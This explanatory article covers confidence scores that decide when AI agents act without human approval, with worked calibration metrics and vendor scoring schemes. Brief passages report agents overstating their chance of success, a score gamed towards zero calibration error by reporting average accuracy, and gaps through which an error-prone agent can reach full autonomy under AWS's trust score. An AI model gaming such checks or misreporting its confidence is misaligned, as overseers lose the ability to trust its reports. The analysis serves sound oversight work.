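# Confidence scores for autonomous AI decisions: how factors are weighted into one number and how well it matches actual error rates

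## What does a confidence score claim, and how is the claim checked?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools or software, often over many steps, such as looking up an order, editing a file or issuing a refund. Having a person approve every action is slow, and letting the agent act without any approval is risky, so a common compromise is to use a confidence score. The system scores each action the agent proposes and compares the score with a threshold. The agent acts alone if the score is above the threshold and waits for a person if it is below. Some systems prompt the language model inside the agent to estimate how likely it is to be right, and use that estimate (its stated confidence) as the score. Others compute a composite score by a fixed rule from several measured inputs, or factors, such as data quality, similarity to past cases and the agent's track record.

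Triage Warden's *Confidence Scoring*, the documentation of a tool for handling security alerts, describes an agent that examines a suspicious email and returns a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1. If the verdict is "malicious" and the confidence is 0.9 or more, the software quarantines the email with no human involved. At 0.7 or less, an analyst has to approve. The two sample rules don't cover the scores in between. According to the documentation, about 90% of the verdicts at 0.9 should be correct, which anyone with a log of verdicts and outcomes can check.

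### Four meanings of the number

Not every score carries a claim of this sort. Vendors put the same kind of number on quite different quantities.

In the simplest case, a confidence score is meant to be the probability that a particular action is right. MongoDB's *Build Trust in Agentic AI* (2026) follows a customer-service agent through a refund and describes its confidence input as the "technical probability of agent correctness". Each step has its own score. In the example, it is 0.90 when the agent reads the customer's request, 0.70 when it checks eligibility against a complex order history, and 0.95 when it is about to pay. MongoDB then lowers each score according to the harm a mistake would do, so the number compared with the threshold is no longer a probability.

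A score may instead estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains agents to report this probability at every step, because the final outcome can be judged more clearly than a single step. A long task can usually be completed in many ways, so several actions may be correct at a given moment.

It is tempting to get the task's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show with a coin why this fails. Take a task with two steps that needs both to succeed, and let each step succeed when one and the same coin lands heads. A score of 0.5 on each step is exactly right. The product is 0.25, yet the task succeeds half the time, because the steps stand or fall together. Now let the second step succeed on tails. The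 step scores are as accurate as before and the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the general formula is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each have a 90% chance of success and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, multiplying gives 0.81, but the true probability that both succeed is 0.855. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, Lin and colleagues found positive correlation between steps in both models they tested, and multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the success rate for all but the shortest runs. Multiplying also treats any wrong step as a failure of the whole task, but an agent that retries a failed tool call can take a wrong action and still succeed.

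Layerup's *Confidence Engine*, which documents an insurance underwriting agent, describes a score meant to reflect "genuine evidential quality". Every case starts at 100 and loses points for gaps and conflicts, such as a page the scanner could not read, two documents with different dates of birth, or a situation that no written rule covers. In Layerup's example settings, a case at 90 or above needs no mandatory review and a case below 75 goes to a senior underwriter. Layerup does not promise that the agent would get 68% of cases scoring 68 right, and the score does not imply this, because the agent can make the right decision from a thin file or the wrong one from a complete file.

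The number may also rate the agent rather than a single decision. In AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a trust score from 0 to 100 is a weighted average of accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency over the agent's last 50 actions. The score determines which of four permission tiers the agent gets, from read-only to full access. At any moment, the score is the same for a routine lookup and an unusual deletion, so it cannot identify which action is about to go wrong. AWS checks each tool call separately for that purpose.

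An analyst can test calibration only for the two probabilities, that an action is right and that a task succeeds, because only they predict a frequency. An evidence index or an agent rating may still rank cases usefully. With enough past cases whose outcomes are known, an analyst can also fit a mapping from index values to success rates, which is called recalibration. The mapping produces probabilities that can be checked against outcomes.

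### What counts as right

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that every standard check needs only two inputs per case, a confidence score and a judgment of whether the output was correct. Most benchmarks already supply both. Yet they found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

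Judgments of correctness deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) studies a search system for questions that need several documents, and counts a search as successful if every required passage is among the top five results. This definition is precise, but it doesn't cover whether the final answer is correct. When answers are free text, researchers often use another language model to judge them. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does this for whole agent runs and reports that the judge agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time on a checked sample. The remaining 5–10% disagreement is about as large as many of the calibration errors that such a study is meant to detect.

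Errors in the answer key similarly distort the check. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will look overconfident if the reference answer is wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. An earlier audit had found faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Many agents looked better calibrated on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set.

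### Calibration, with a worked example

Once "right" has a definition, so does calibration. A score is calibrated if, for every value c that it takes,

P(right | score = c) = c

If confidence scores match actual success rates, 90% of actions scored 0.9 turn out right, as do 60% of those scored 0.6. These rates describe groups of actions, so a single failure at 0.9 does not show that the score is wrong, since one in ten such actions is expected to fail.

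To measure how far a score falls short, analysts sort past actions into bands by score and compare each band's average score with its success rate. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of actions in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of actions in band b, N the total, acc_b the share of the band that was right, and conf_b the band's mean score. Suppose an agent has taken 1,000 actions with known outcomes, and the scoring rule produced just three values:

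| Score | Actions | Right | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07. The score is too high in every band. An operator who lets through the 600 actions scored 0.95 will expect 30 mistakes and get 60.

The Brier score needs no bands. It is the mean squared difference between the score c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one:

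Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The 0.95 band contributes 540 × 0.05² + 60 × 0.95² = 55.5, the 0.80 band 66 and the 0.60 band 26. These add up to 147.5, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.1475. More than a third of the total comes from the 60 actions that scored 0.95 and failed.

A lower squared error is better, and reporting a score other than the true chance of being right cannot lower the expected error. If an action's true chance of being right is p, the expected squared error of a score c is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term doesn't depend on the score, and the second is zero only when c equals p. For an action with a 70% chance of being right, the expected squared error is 0.21 for a score of 0.7 and 0.25 for a score of 0.9.

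ECE, however, does not penalize a score for failing to separate right actions from wrong ones. In the example, 800 of the 1,000 actions were right, so a rule that gives every action 0.80 is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a system can push its ECE towards zero by always reporting its average accuracy. This constant score is useless for routing, because a threshold above 0.80 stops all 1,000 actions and any other threshold lets them all through.

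The Brier score does differ between the two, at 0.16 for the constant and 0.1475 for the three-value score. A standard decomposition, which Lin and colleagues trace to Murphy's 1973 work, explains the difference. The Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating good cases from bad, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. For the three-value score, this is 0.0055 − 0.018 + 0.16. The constant has no penalty or credit, so its score is 0.16. The success-rate term also makes Brier scores hard to compare across tasks. On a task where 95% of actions are right, a constant 0.95 achieves 0.0475 without separating good cases from bad.

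### Discrimination and the risk–coverage curve

What the constant lacks is discrimination, the ability to rank right actions above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC:

AUROC = P(score of a random right action > score of a random wrong action)

with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence; the AUROC is how often the bet wins. In the example there are 800 × 200 = 160,000 such pairs. The right action has the higher score in 86,100 of them and the scores tie in 53,800, which gives an AUROC of about 0.706. For the constant every pair is a tie, and the result is 0.5, no better than guessing.

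How ties are treated can matter a good deal. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives ties no credit, so under it the example would score 0.538 and the constant would score 0. Ties are also common. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its answers.

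Because AUROC depends only on order, it is blind to inflated numbers. Replace 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 with the success rates 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, and the miscalibration disappears while the ranking stays as it was:

| Score for the same 1,000 actions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.1475 | 0.706 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 0.142 | 0.706 |
| Constant 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

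Real agents, too, can improve in calibration without improving in discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues measured both on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks such as web research, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

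A high AUROC can also mislead when the data are steps from many runs. Hathidara notes that a step from a successful run may outscore a step from a failed one because the task was easy, the attempt was going well, or the run was nearly over. In one of Hathidara's experiments, a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.787 on ALFWorld and 0.855 on TextWorld, a set of text games. The confidence that Hathidara trained the model to state reached 0.681 and 0.722 on the same benchmarks. The stated confidence did better only on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it scored 0.850 against the predictor's 0.799. A fairer test compares successful and failed attempts at the same task at the same step.

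Neither ECE nor AUROC gives an operator the figure that matters most in daily use, which is how many mistakes will get through at a given threshold. The risk–coverage curve does. For each threshold τ it plots two quantities:

Coverage(τ) = share of actions with score ≥ τ

Risk(τ) = P(wrong | score ≥ τ)

In the example, the agent handles 60% of actions alone at a threshold of 0.95, with an error rate of 10%. At 0.80 it handles 90% with 16.7% errors, and at 0.60 it handles everything with 20%. Recalibration changes the number attached to each threshold but not the curve relating coverage, the share of actions handled alone, to the error rate. Bacellar proves that this curve is flat for a score with no information about success, so the error rate among the remaining cases stays the same however many the system holds back. Bacellar's own score, a formula fitted to past searches, does better.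 On one set of questions, the search failed 39.5% of the time overall and 20.6% of the time among the half with the highest scores.

Raising the threshold can increase the error rate among accepted cases. When Bacellar raised it in 100 small steps, that error rate went up at 19 of the steps on one dataset and at 51 on another. The curve also gives every mistake the same weight, whether it is a wrong refund of $5 or $5,000, and it doesn't show how to pick a threshold that will work on new cases.

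### How bands and small samples distort ECE

The score in the worked example took only three values. Usually the analyst has to choose the boundaries between bands, and the ECE depends on that choice. Dai and Wang computed the ECE of GPT-5.2 on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. It was 0.082 with ten bands of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bands holding equal numbers of cases. The model's answers and stated confidence were the same in all three calculations. Its stated confidence clusters on a few values such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a boundary moves many cases from one band to another.

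Wide bands can hide calibration errors because overconfident and underconfident cases in the same band cancel out. Narrow bands avoid this but contain fewer cases, so chance has a larger effect on each band's success rate. These random deviations do not cancel between bands, because ECE adds up absolute gaps. If ten actions each have a 90% chance of being right and a score of 0.9, the score is perfectly calibrated. Yet often eight or ten of them will succeed instead of nine, and the average gap between score and success rate is 0.07, which equals the entire ECE of the miscalibrated score above. With 1,000 actions in the band, the average gap falls below 0.01.

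Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated the effect by simulation. They drew a million samples of 200 cases each from a perfectly calibrated model and computed the ECE with 15 bands of equal width. The ECE was systematically large, even though the model's true calibration error was zero. For miscalibrated models, the estimate can err in either direction. The best number of bands grows with sample size, and bands with equal numbers of cases gave less biased results than bands of equal width. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, later derived theoretical limits on the bias for both kinds of band and used them to find a number of bands that minimizes it.

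The bias matters in practice because people use ECE to choose between recalibration methods. Roelofs and colleagues used a more careful estimate of the true error to identify the best method for each of ten image classifiers. Choosing by standard ECE led to the same method for three of the ten, compared with seven when they used their less biased variant. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of cases and the type of bands used to calculate it.

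### What a pooled figure can hide

Even with plenty of data and well-chosen bands, ECE can be 0 when the score is wrong for particular types of action, because ECE averages over the whole sample. The recalibrated score assigns 0.90 to 600 actions, and 540 of them are right. If 400 of these are address changes, with 392 right, and 200 are refunds, with 148 right, the ECE is still exactly 0. But 26% of the refunds and 2% of the address changes fail, while the score implies 10% for both.

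Lin and colleagues found this pattern across the course of a task. They had an agent built on the model Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions by searching for documents, with at most six steps per question. At every step, the agent stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. The ECE over all 954 statements was 0.125, which combined errors in opposite directions. The stated probability was 9.6 percentage points too low early in a run and 28.6 points too high late in a run. When the team fitted a single recalibration map to all the statements, the ECE dropped to 0.028, but the overconfidence at the late steps was essentially unchanged. Those steps carried little weight in the total because two thirds of the runs ended after exactly three steps.

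Lin and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the signed gap, the mean score minus the success rate, separately for each stage. It shows whether scores are too high or too low, and it needs fewer cases than a banded expected calibration error (ECE). The largest ECE among the groups is less reliable. In their simulation of a predictor that was perfectly calibrated at every step, chance alone typically made the worst group's ECE 2.2 times the pooled ECE.

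A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires the score to be calibrated within every group on a list, including groups that overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models, with groups based on features of the prompt and the response. However, someone has to choose the groups, and they may leave out one for which the score is miscalibrated. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) tries to do without a list by using a language model's internal representations of the inputs to locate regions where confidence is too high or too low. Two inputs with the same score can fall in different regions, one where the score is too high and one where it is too low.

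Finer groups contain fewer cases, so chance has a larger effect on each group's observed success rate. If an operator sorts 1,000 actions into ten types and ten score bands, each group holds ten actions on average. In a group of ten with a true success rate of 90%, the observed rate differs from the true rate by about 7 percentage points on average, even when the scores are accurate.

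## What goes into the score, and how is each factor measured?

Most documented composite scores include data quality, similarity to past cases and track record, and many add the model's stated confidence. Designers have to choose how many points an unreadable page or a run of successes is worth, since neither is itself a number. The score reflects only the problems they chose to measure.

### Data quality

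Layerup's underwriting engine, for example, starts each case at 100 and subtracts points. An application for disability insurance typically consists of seven to fifteen files, such as doctors' reports, tax returns and pharmacy records. The engine rates five "evidence domains", and Layerup's *IDI Underwriting Agent* lists the weight of each. The last two columns show the domain scores for two example cases, which Layerup scores at 94 and 72 overall.

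| Evidence domain | Weight | Case scored 94 | Case scored 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between documents | 0.30 | 96 | 61 |
| Coverage by the insurer's written rules | 0.25 | 100 | not shown |
| Legibility and completeness of documents | 0.20 | 93 | 84 |
| Certainty of the model's reasoning | 0.15 | 91 | not shown |
| Fit with outside records | 0.10 | 88 | not shown |

Each domain loses points for specific defects. If software cannot read a page, the deduction depends on how much the missing field matters to the decision. Missing pages, password-protected files and outdated documents also lower the score. When two documents give different values for the same fact, the agent records both without choosing between them and lowers the score.

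If the agent cannot establish an essential fact at all, the case goes to a senior underwriter whatever its total score. Without this rule, a case could get 0 for its fit with outside records and 100 for everything else, and still reach 90, the score that exempts it from mandatory review in Layerup's example settings.

Some defects compound. A scanned report in a foreign language must go through text recognition and then translation. If each is 90% accurate, Layerup puts the accuracy of the extracted data at 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This is correct if the translation software gets 90% of the correctly read items right. If someone measured the two rates separately on the same items, the accuracy could be anywhere from 80%, if the two stages fail on different items, to 90%, if they fail on the same ones.

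The score of 94 can be recomputed from the table. The weighted average is 94.85, which Layerup apparently truncates to a whole number. The score of 72 can't be reproduced from the published figures. In that case, Layerup deducts 22 points because a tax return shows an income of $142,000 while an employer's letter shows $118,500, and another 11 because a doctor's signature is hard to read. The two domains shown contribute 0.30 × 61 + 0.20 × 84 = 35.1 points, so the other three would need an average domain score of about 74 to supply the remaining 36.9. Layerup lists no deductions for those three, and with full marks in all of them the case would score 85.1.

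The penalties don't explain the domain scores either. Subtracting the 22-point penalty from 100 gives 78, but that domain's score is 61; subtracting the 11-point penalty gives 89, but that domain's score is 84. Subtracting both from 100 gives 67. Layerup mentions a "cascade multiplier" that enlarges the deduction when several defects are related, but doesn't give its value or the rule that turns the signature's recognition confidence of 0.61 into 11 points. Without these, an auditor can see which problems lowered the score but can't check the arithmetic.

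Layerup also reports an ECE of 0.8% and a Brier score of 0.009 for this agent, on synthetic cases that its own team built. Both are calculated by treating the score as a probability, and they are hard to reconcile with the other results. About 99% of the agent's recommendations matched the underwriters' labels, while 58.4% of cases scored in the top tier, 28.7% in the middle and 12.9% in the bottom. If the top tier starts at 90 and the middle tier at 75, as in the example settings, the average score cannot exceed 93.9. The ECE is never smaller than the gap between the average score and the overall success rate, so it should be at least 5%. The test may have used different thresholds, but they would have to be much higher to allow an ECE of 0.8%.

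Even an accurate measure of data quality misses some errors. Checks for agreement only catch contradictions, so they miss a false income that an applicant gives on every form. Outside records can help where they exist, as in a Layerup example where pharmacy data show three purchases of an antidepressant that the applicant did not disclose. Before new underwriting rules go live, Layerup also reruns old cases and blocks the release if any score moves by more than 8 points or the average by more than 3. This catches unstable scores but not scores that are wrong by the same amount every time.

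For agents that look things up, data quality includes whether the search found the right material. Search software usually scores each passage by how similar its meaning is to the question, and common toolkits let developers discard passages below a cutoff. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested whether the highest similarity score predicts a successful search, using 11 search models and 28 datasets. On ordinary questions, the best models reached an AUROC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On BRIGHT, a collection of questions that require reasoning, all 11 fell between 0.52 and 0.61. A passage on the right subject can violate a condition in the question, such as a date, with little effect on its similarity score.

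The gap between the best score and a lower-ranked one is more informative than the top score alone. A top passage scoring 0.85 hardly stands out if the 25th scores 0.84, but if the 25th scores 0.50, the search has probably found something specific. Holdcroft and colleagues had a language model answer 1,384 BRIGHT questions from the retrieved passages. It got 63.5% right overall, 65.8% among the tenth of questions with the highest top scores, and 74.1% among the tenth with the largest gaps.

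When a question needs several documents, the search may find one and miss another. Bacellar's formula for such questions combines up to nine measurements, including the top score, its lead over the next one and the number of words in the question. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that chain several facts together, the formula had an ECE of 0.035. Question length mattered most on MuSiQue, where longer questions tend to involve more steps, but on HoVer, a set of claims to verify, the average of the top three similarity scores mattered most. A retrieval measure chosen by testing on one kind of question may therefore do poorly on another.

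Bacellar also argues that failures are easier to predict when a language model re-ranks the search results than when the system relies on similarity alone. The results support this only weakly. On MuSiQue, accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage was 0.790 with re-ranking and 0.556 without. But the system also fails more often without re-ranking, and ordering the questions at random would give 0.576 with it and 0.366 without. The formula's gain over random ordering was therefore similar in both cases, at 0.21 with re-ranking and 0.19 without. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the gain was smaller with re-ranking (0.11) than without it (0.25).

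### Similarity to past cases

The similarity scores in search engines also serve to compare a new case with old ones, a factor that vendors often call pattern match. It relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers train the model to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The usual comparison treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

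cosine similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator divides out the lengths of the arrows they represent. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and arrows at right angles have a similarity of 0.

Adjudon's *Confidence Engine*, which describes a commercial service for scoring agents' decisions, gives this factor 30% of the composite. The service embeds each decision together with its input and compares the result with the agent's stored past decisions. According to Adjudon, a score near 1 means the agent has made very similar decisions many times, and a score near 0 means the case is unprecedented. Adjudon doesn't explain whether the score reflects the closest match or an average over many matches. A single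 near-identical precedent would be enough for a high score if only the closest match counts, but it would have little effect on an average.

A low similarity is a sensible reason to involve a person, but a high one is weaker evidence that the agent can act alone, partly because embeddings can miss the detail that decides a case. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.96 between two long sentences about grant funding that differ by two words. Negating one of them reverses its meaning, yet the similarity rises to 0.98. A refund agent could similarly treat "the customer returned the item" and "the customer did not return the item" as the same case.

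Embedding models also compare quantities poorly. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models on quantities such as lengths and weights. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the models respond to how a number is written. On average, the models rated the closer of two quantities as more similar 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best model reached 75%. Fitting new weights to the entries of the embeddings improved this by less than two percentage points on held-out data, so reweighting alone does not solve the problem.

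*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found that accuracy also depends on the number's format. Embedding models were most accurate on decimals such as 0.5, at 62%, and did about as well as guessing on four-digit whole numbers. Many payments and refunds are four-digit amounts, so a system that has to distinguish a $1,200 claim from a $9,800 one should compare the amounts directly.

Even a perfect measure of similarity would not show that a case is easy. An agent may have handled hundreds of disputed refunds and got a quarter of them wrong, and the next disputed refund will still look familiar. Similarity becomes informative about errors only when the system combines it with the outcomes of the earlier cases, for instance as a weighted average:

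estimated success rate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if the agent handled past case i correctly and 0 if it did not, and wᵢ is that case's similarity to the new one. Suppose the three closest cases have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the agent got only the least similar one right. The average similarity is high, at 0.8, but the estimated success rate is only 0.7 / 2.4 = 0.29. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) uses an average of this kind to choose how an agent should draw on its memory, but also gives older cases less weight and subtracts a penalty for extra model calls.

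Scoring a decision by its similarity to past ones requires reliable outcomes, which stored decisions do not always have. Adjudon says it compares new decisions with past ones "with known outcomes", but also that every approved decision joins the store. In its *Traces & Confidence Scoring*, "approved" means the decision scored above the threshold and broke no policy. If the service works as these descriptions suggest, a wrong decision with a high score becomes a precedent. If the agent repeats the mistake, the similarity score might rise from 0.60 to 0.95, which adds 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105 to the composite. The repeated mistake could then pass a threshold it would otherwise have missed, unless someone has found the first one and removed it from the store.

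Past errors can also make new ones more likely, because many agents use stored cases as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with AgentDriver, a driving agent. When the researchers put errors into its initial memory, performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs, even though the agent stored nothing new. If such an agent's confidence score included a similarity factor, that factor would raise the score in cases where a bad precedent had misled the agent.

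Wang and colleagues describe a longer loop. An agent derives a faulty rule from its past runs, acts on it, stores the result, and later derives the same rule again from that record. Deleting the rule doesn't necessarily break the loop, since the runs it influenced remain in memory. They compared agents that stored only their past runs with agents that also stored the lessons they had drawn from them. With the model Llama-4-Scout, adding the lessons lowered the success rate on ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, from 41.6% to 33.3%. Results varied by model, and with Gemma-4-31B the lessons helped on two of three benchmarks.

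### Track record

A track record seems to avoid these problems because it counts results. AWS's trust score, which rates an agent on its last 50 actions, is a documented example:

trust score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

Accuracy here means completing tasks correctly, measured against expected outcomes. Safety covers staying within permitted tools and boundaries, and consistency means a stable pattern of tool use. Compliance includes the quality of the agent's reasoning before it acts, and efficiency reflects how few retries it needs.

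The top tier, with full access and only after-the-fact audits, covers scores from 91 to 100. To keep agents from moving back and forth between tiers, AWS requires a score 5 points above a tier's floor for promotion, so an agent must sustain a score of 96 over the whole window to enter the top tier. An agent with full marks on everything except accuracy gets 75 points from the other four dimensions. An accuracy of 84% adds 0.25 × 84 = 21 points, for a total of 96, so the agent can earn full autonomy with 8 errors in its last 50 tasks. Its accuracy can then fall to 64%, or 18 errors in 50, before its score reaches the floor of 91.

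Real agents that make this many errors would probably lose points elsewhere. AWS also sets a minimum safety score and immediately demotes any agent that falls below it. The share of proposed actions that human operators reject also limits the safety score. If operators rejected every wrong action by the agent that is 84% accurate, its safety score could not exceed 84, and its total would drop to 92.8, too low for promotion. But this limit protects against errors only if people review actions beforehand. In the top tier they no longer do, so the rejections that would reveal a decline become rare.

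Fifty actions are also too few to establish that an agent is reliable. Suppose an agent has made no errors in n independent actions. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50, the bound is 5.8%, so an agent that gets more than one action in twenty wrong can still complete 50 actions without an error. Lowering the bound to 1% requires 299 actions without an error, and lowering it to 0.1% requires about 3,000.

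The bound rises with each error, and its general version for any number of errors is the Clopper–Pearson bound. One error in 50 gives an upper limit of 9.1%. The agent with 8 errors in 50 has an observed error rate of 16% and an upper limit of 27%.

These limits apply to a single batch of actions chosen in advance. A system that monitors an agent continuously gives it many chances for a lucky run. An agent with a true error rate of 5.8% has a 5% chance of making no errors in any one batch of 50 actions, but a 64% chance of at least one error-free batch in 20.

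The calculation also assumes that every action has the same chance of failing, which is rarely true when an agent does several kinds of work. If an agent's last 50 actions were 42 simple lookups, all correct, and 8 refunds, all wrong, its accuracy is 84%. With full marks on the other factors, it qualifies for the top tier despite getting every refund wrong. Separate records for each type of task would reveal this, but each record would contain fewer actions. If 5 of the 50 actions were refunds and all 5 succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the refund error rate would still be 45%.

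AWS takes the type of task into account in a separate guideline for human review, *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*. It recommends showing the reviewer similar past decisions by the same agent on the same type of operation, and flagging a decision whose confidence differs markedly from the average for that operation. This helps a reviewer notice unusual cases, but it will not reveal that an agent is routinely overconfident about refunds, because the agent's average will be too high as well.

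An agent's track record also reflects how it performed before its latest change. AWS notes that a change to the prompt or model can make an accurate agent unreliable from one day to the next. Any change to the prompt, configuration or tools therefore triggers tests, and a single unauthorized tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release. However, AWS does not mention clearing the 50-action window after a release, so the old version's results may still count.

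Suppose an agent has a perfect record, and then an update passes the tests but makes half of its live actions wrong. Each new action replaces an old success in the window, so measured accuracy falls by an average of one percentage point per action. If the other four dimensions stay at full marks, the score takes about 36 actions to fall to 91, and about 18 of those actions will be wrong. The score would react faster with a shorter window, but the accuracy estimate would be less precise.

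All of this requires the system to learn whether an action was right. If a support agent issues a wrong refund, the customer may not complain until weeks later, when the action has left the window. AWS partly addresses this by adding synthetic cases with known correct behavior and checking which tools the agent calls and in what order. These cases can reveal a sudden decline, but only in the kinds of task their designers included.

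### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Researchers on autonomous robots worked on a similar problem before the current language-model agents existed. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) describes a framework in which a system assesses its own competence through several factors. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, develop it further, with a delivery vehicle that has to cross a road network without getting caught by a pursuer as their running example. The framework has five factors:

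| Factor | Question it addresses |
|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the system understand what the user wants? |
| Model and data validity | Does its picture of the world match what it observes? |
| Solver quality | Is its planning method good enough for this task? |
| Expected outcome | Is a good plan likely to lead to an acceptable result? |
| Historical performance | What does experience with similar tasks suggest? |

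Model and data validity roughly corresponds to data quality, and historical performance covers both similarity to past cases and track record. The other three have no close counterpart in AWS's score. Layerup's check that written rules cover a case is the closest to user intent, but a rule can cover a case without reflecting what the insurer wants.

Israelsen and colleagues work out only two of the factors in detail, expected outcome and solver quality. For the expected outcome, the vehicle simulates the task many times and compares each result with a minimum acceptable one. Let U be the average amount by which results exceed this standard, counting results below it as zero, and L the average shortfall, counting results above it as zero. In its simplest form, the factor is

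expected outcome = (U − L) / (U + L)

The factor ranges from −1, when every simulated run falls short of the standard, to 1, when none does. If one of four runs ends 30 points above the standard, one ends 10 points above it, and two end 10 points below it, U is 10, L is 5, and the factor is 0.33. The factor reflects how far the runs end from the standard, so it is not the probability of success, which is 50% in this example. Someone outside the system has to set the standard, and a lower standard produces a higher score.

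The researchers assess solver quality by comparing the vehicle's planner with a slower one that they trust. On a small road network, planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead performed about as well as the trusted planner. On a larger network, planners that looked 7 or 10 steps ahead did far worse than a trusted one that looked 25 steps ahead. Comparing planners on the larger network exposed this problem before the vehicle set off, when a good record on the small network would have been misleading.

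The researchers find historical performance among the hardest factors to put into a formula. The formula would have to account for related tasks and even the experience of other vehicles, and someone would have to decide how relevant each is to the current task. AWS avoids this difficulty by weighting all 50 recent actions equally.

The framework allows for an overall score, but Israelsen and colleagues call it "largely notional" and do not settle on a formula. They suggest reporting all five factors side by side or using the lowest one. One reason for caution is that the factors depend on each other. In one simulation, the expected outcome was −1 because the planner had not finished its calculations. A supervisor might have concluded that the road network was too difficult, and only the solver-quality factor could have revealed the real cause.

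Some evidence suggests that showing people the factors separately helps them. In an experiment with 255 participants, supervisors decided whether to authorize the vehicle's deliveries. Those who saw both the expected outcome and the solver quality did significantly better than the other groups, including one that saw neither.

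## How far can the model's own stated confidence be trusted?

Many composite scores include the model's stated confidence, partly because getting it takes only a prompt, while data quality, similarity and track record require some measurement outside the model. In published tests, agents have usually overstated their chance of success, and their stated confidence has often separated successes from failures only slightly better than guessing.

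### How systems obtain the number

The most common method is to ask the model for its confidence after it finishes a task. Rabanser and colleagues did this by sending each agent one more prompt, with the whole conversation still in its context. They told the agent to consider errors during the run and ambiguities in the task, explained the scale (81–100 means "very confident"), and asked for only a number from 0 to 100. If the reply contained no usable number, the software estimated one from the count of errors during the run.

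Confidence can also be estimated before or during the task. An early estimate helps an operator decide whether to give the task to the agent, and one made partway through can trigger a call for help. The estimate may come from the agent itself or from a second copy of the same model that only inspects the agent's work. The available information differs at each stage, so a 0.8 from before the task and a 0.8 from after it need not mean the same thing.

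Stated confidence is different from the probabilities a language model computes as it writes. The model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A common summary is the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible token. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.06 if the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, and 0.69 if it gives each 50%. Averaging over an action's tokens gives a confidence signal, with low entropy meaning high confidence. But the signal concerns wording. An agent can be almost certain how to phrase a refund request and still send it for the wrong order.

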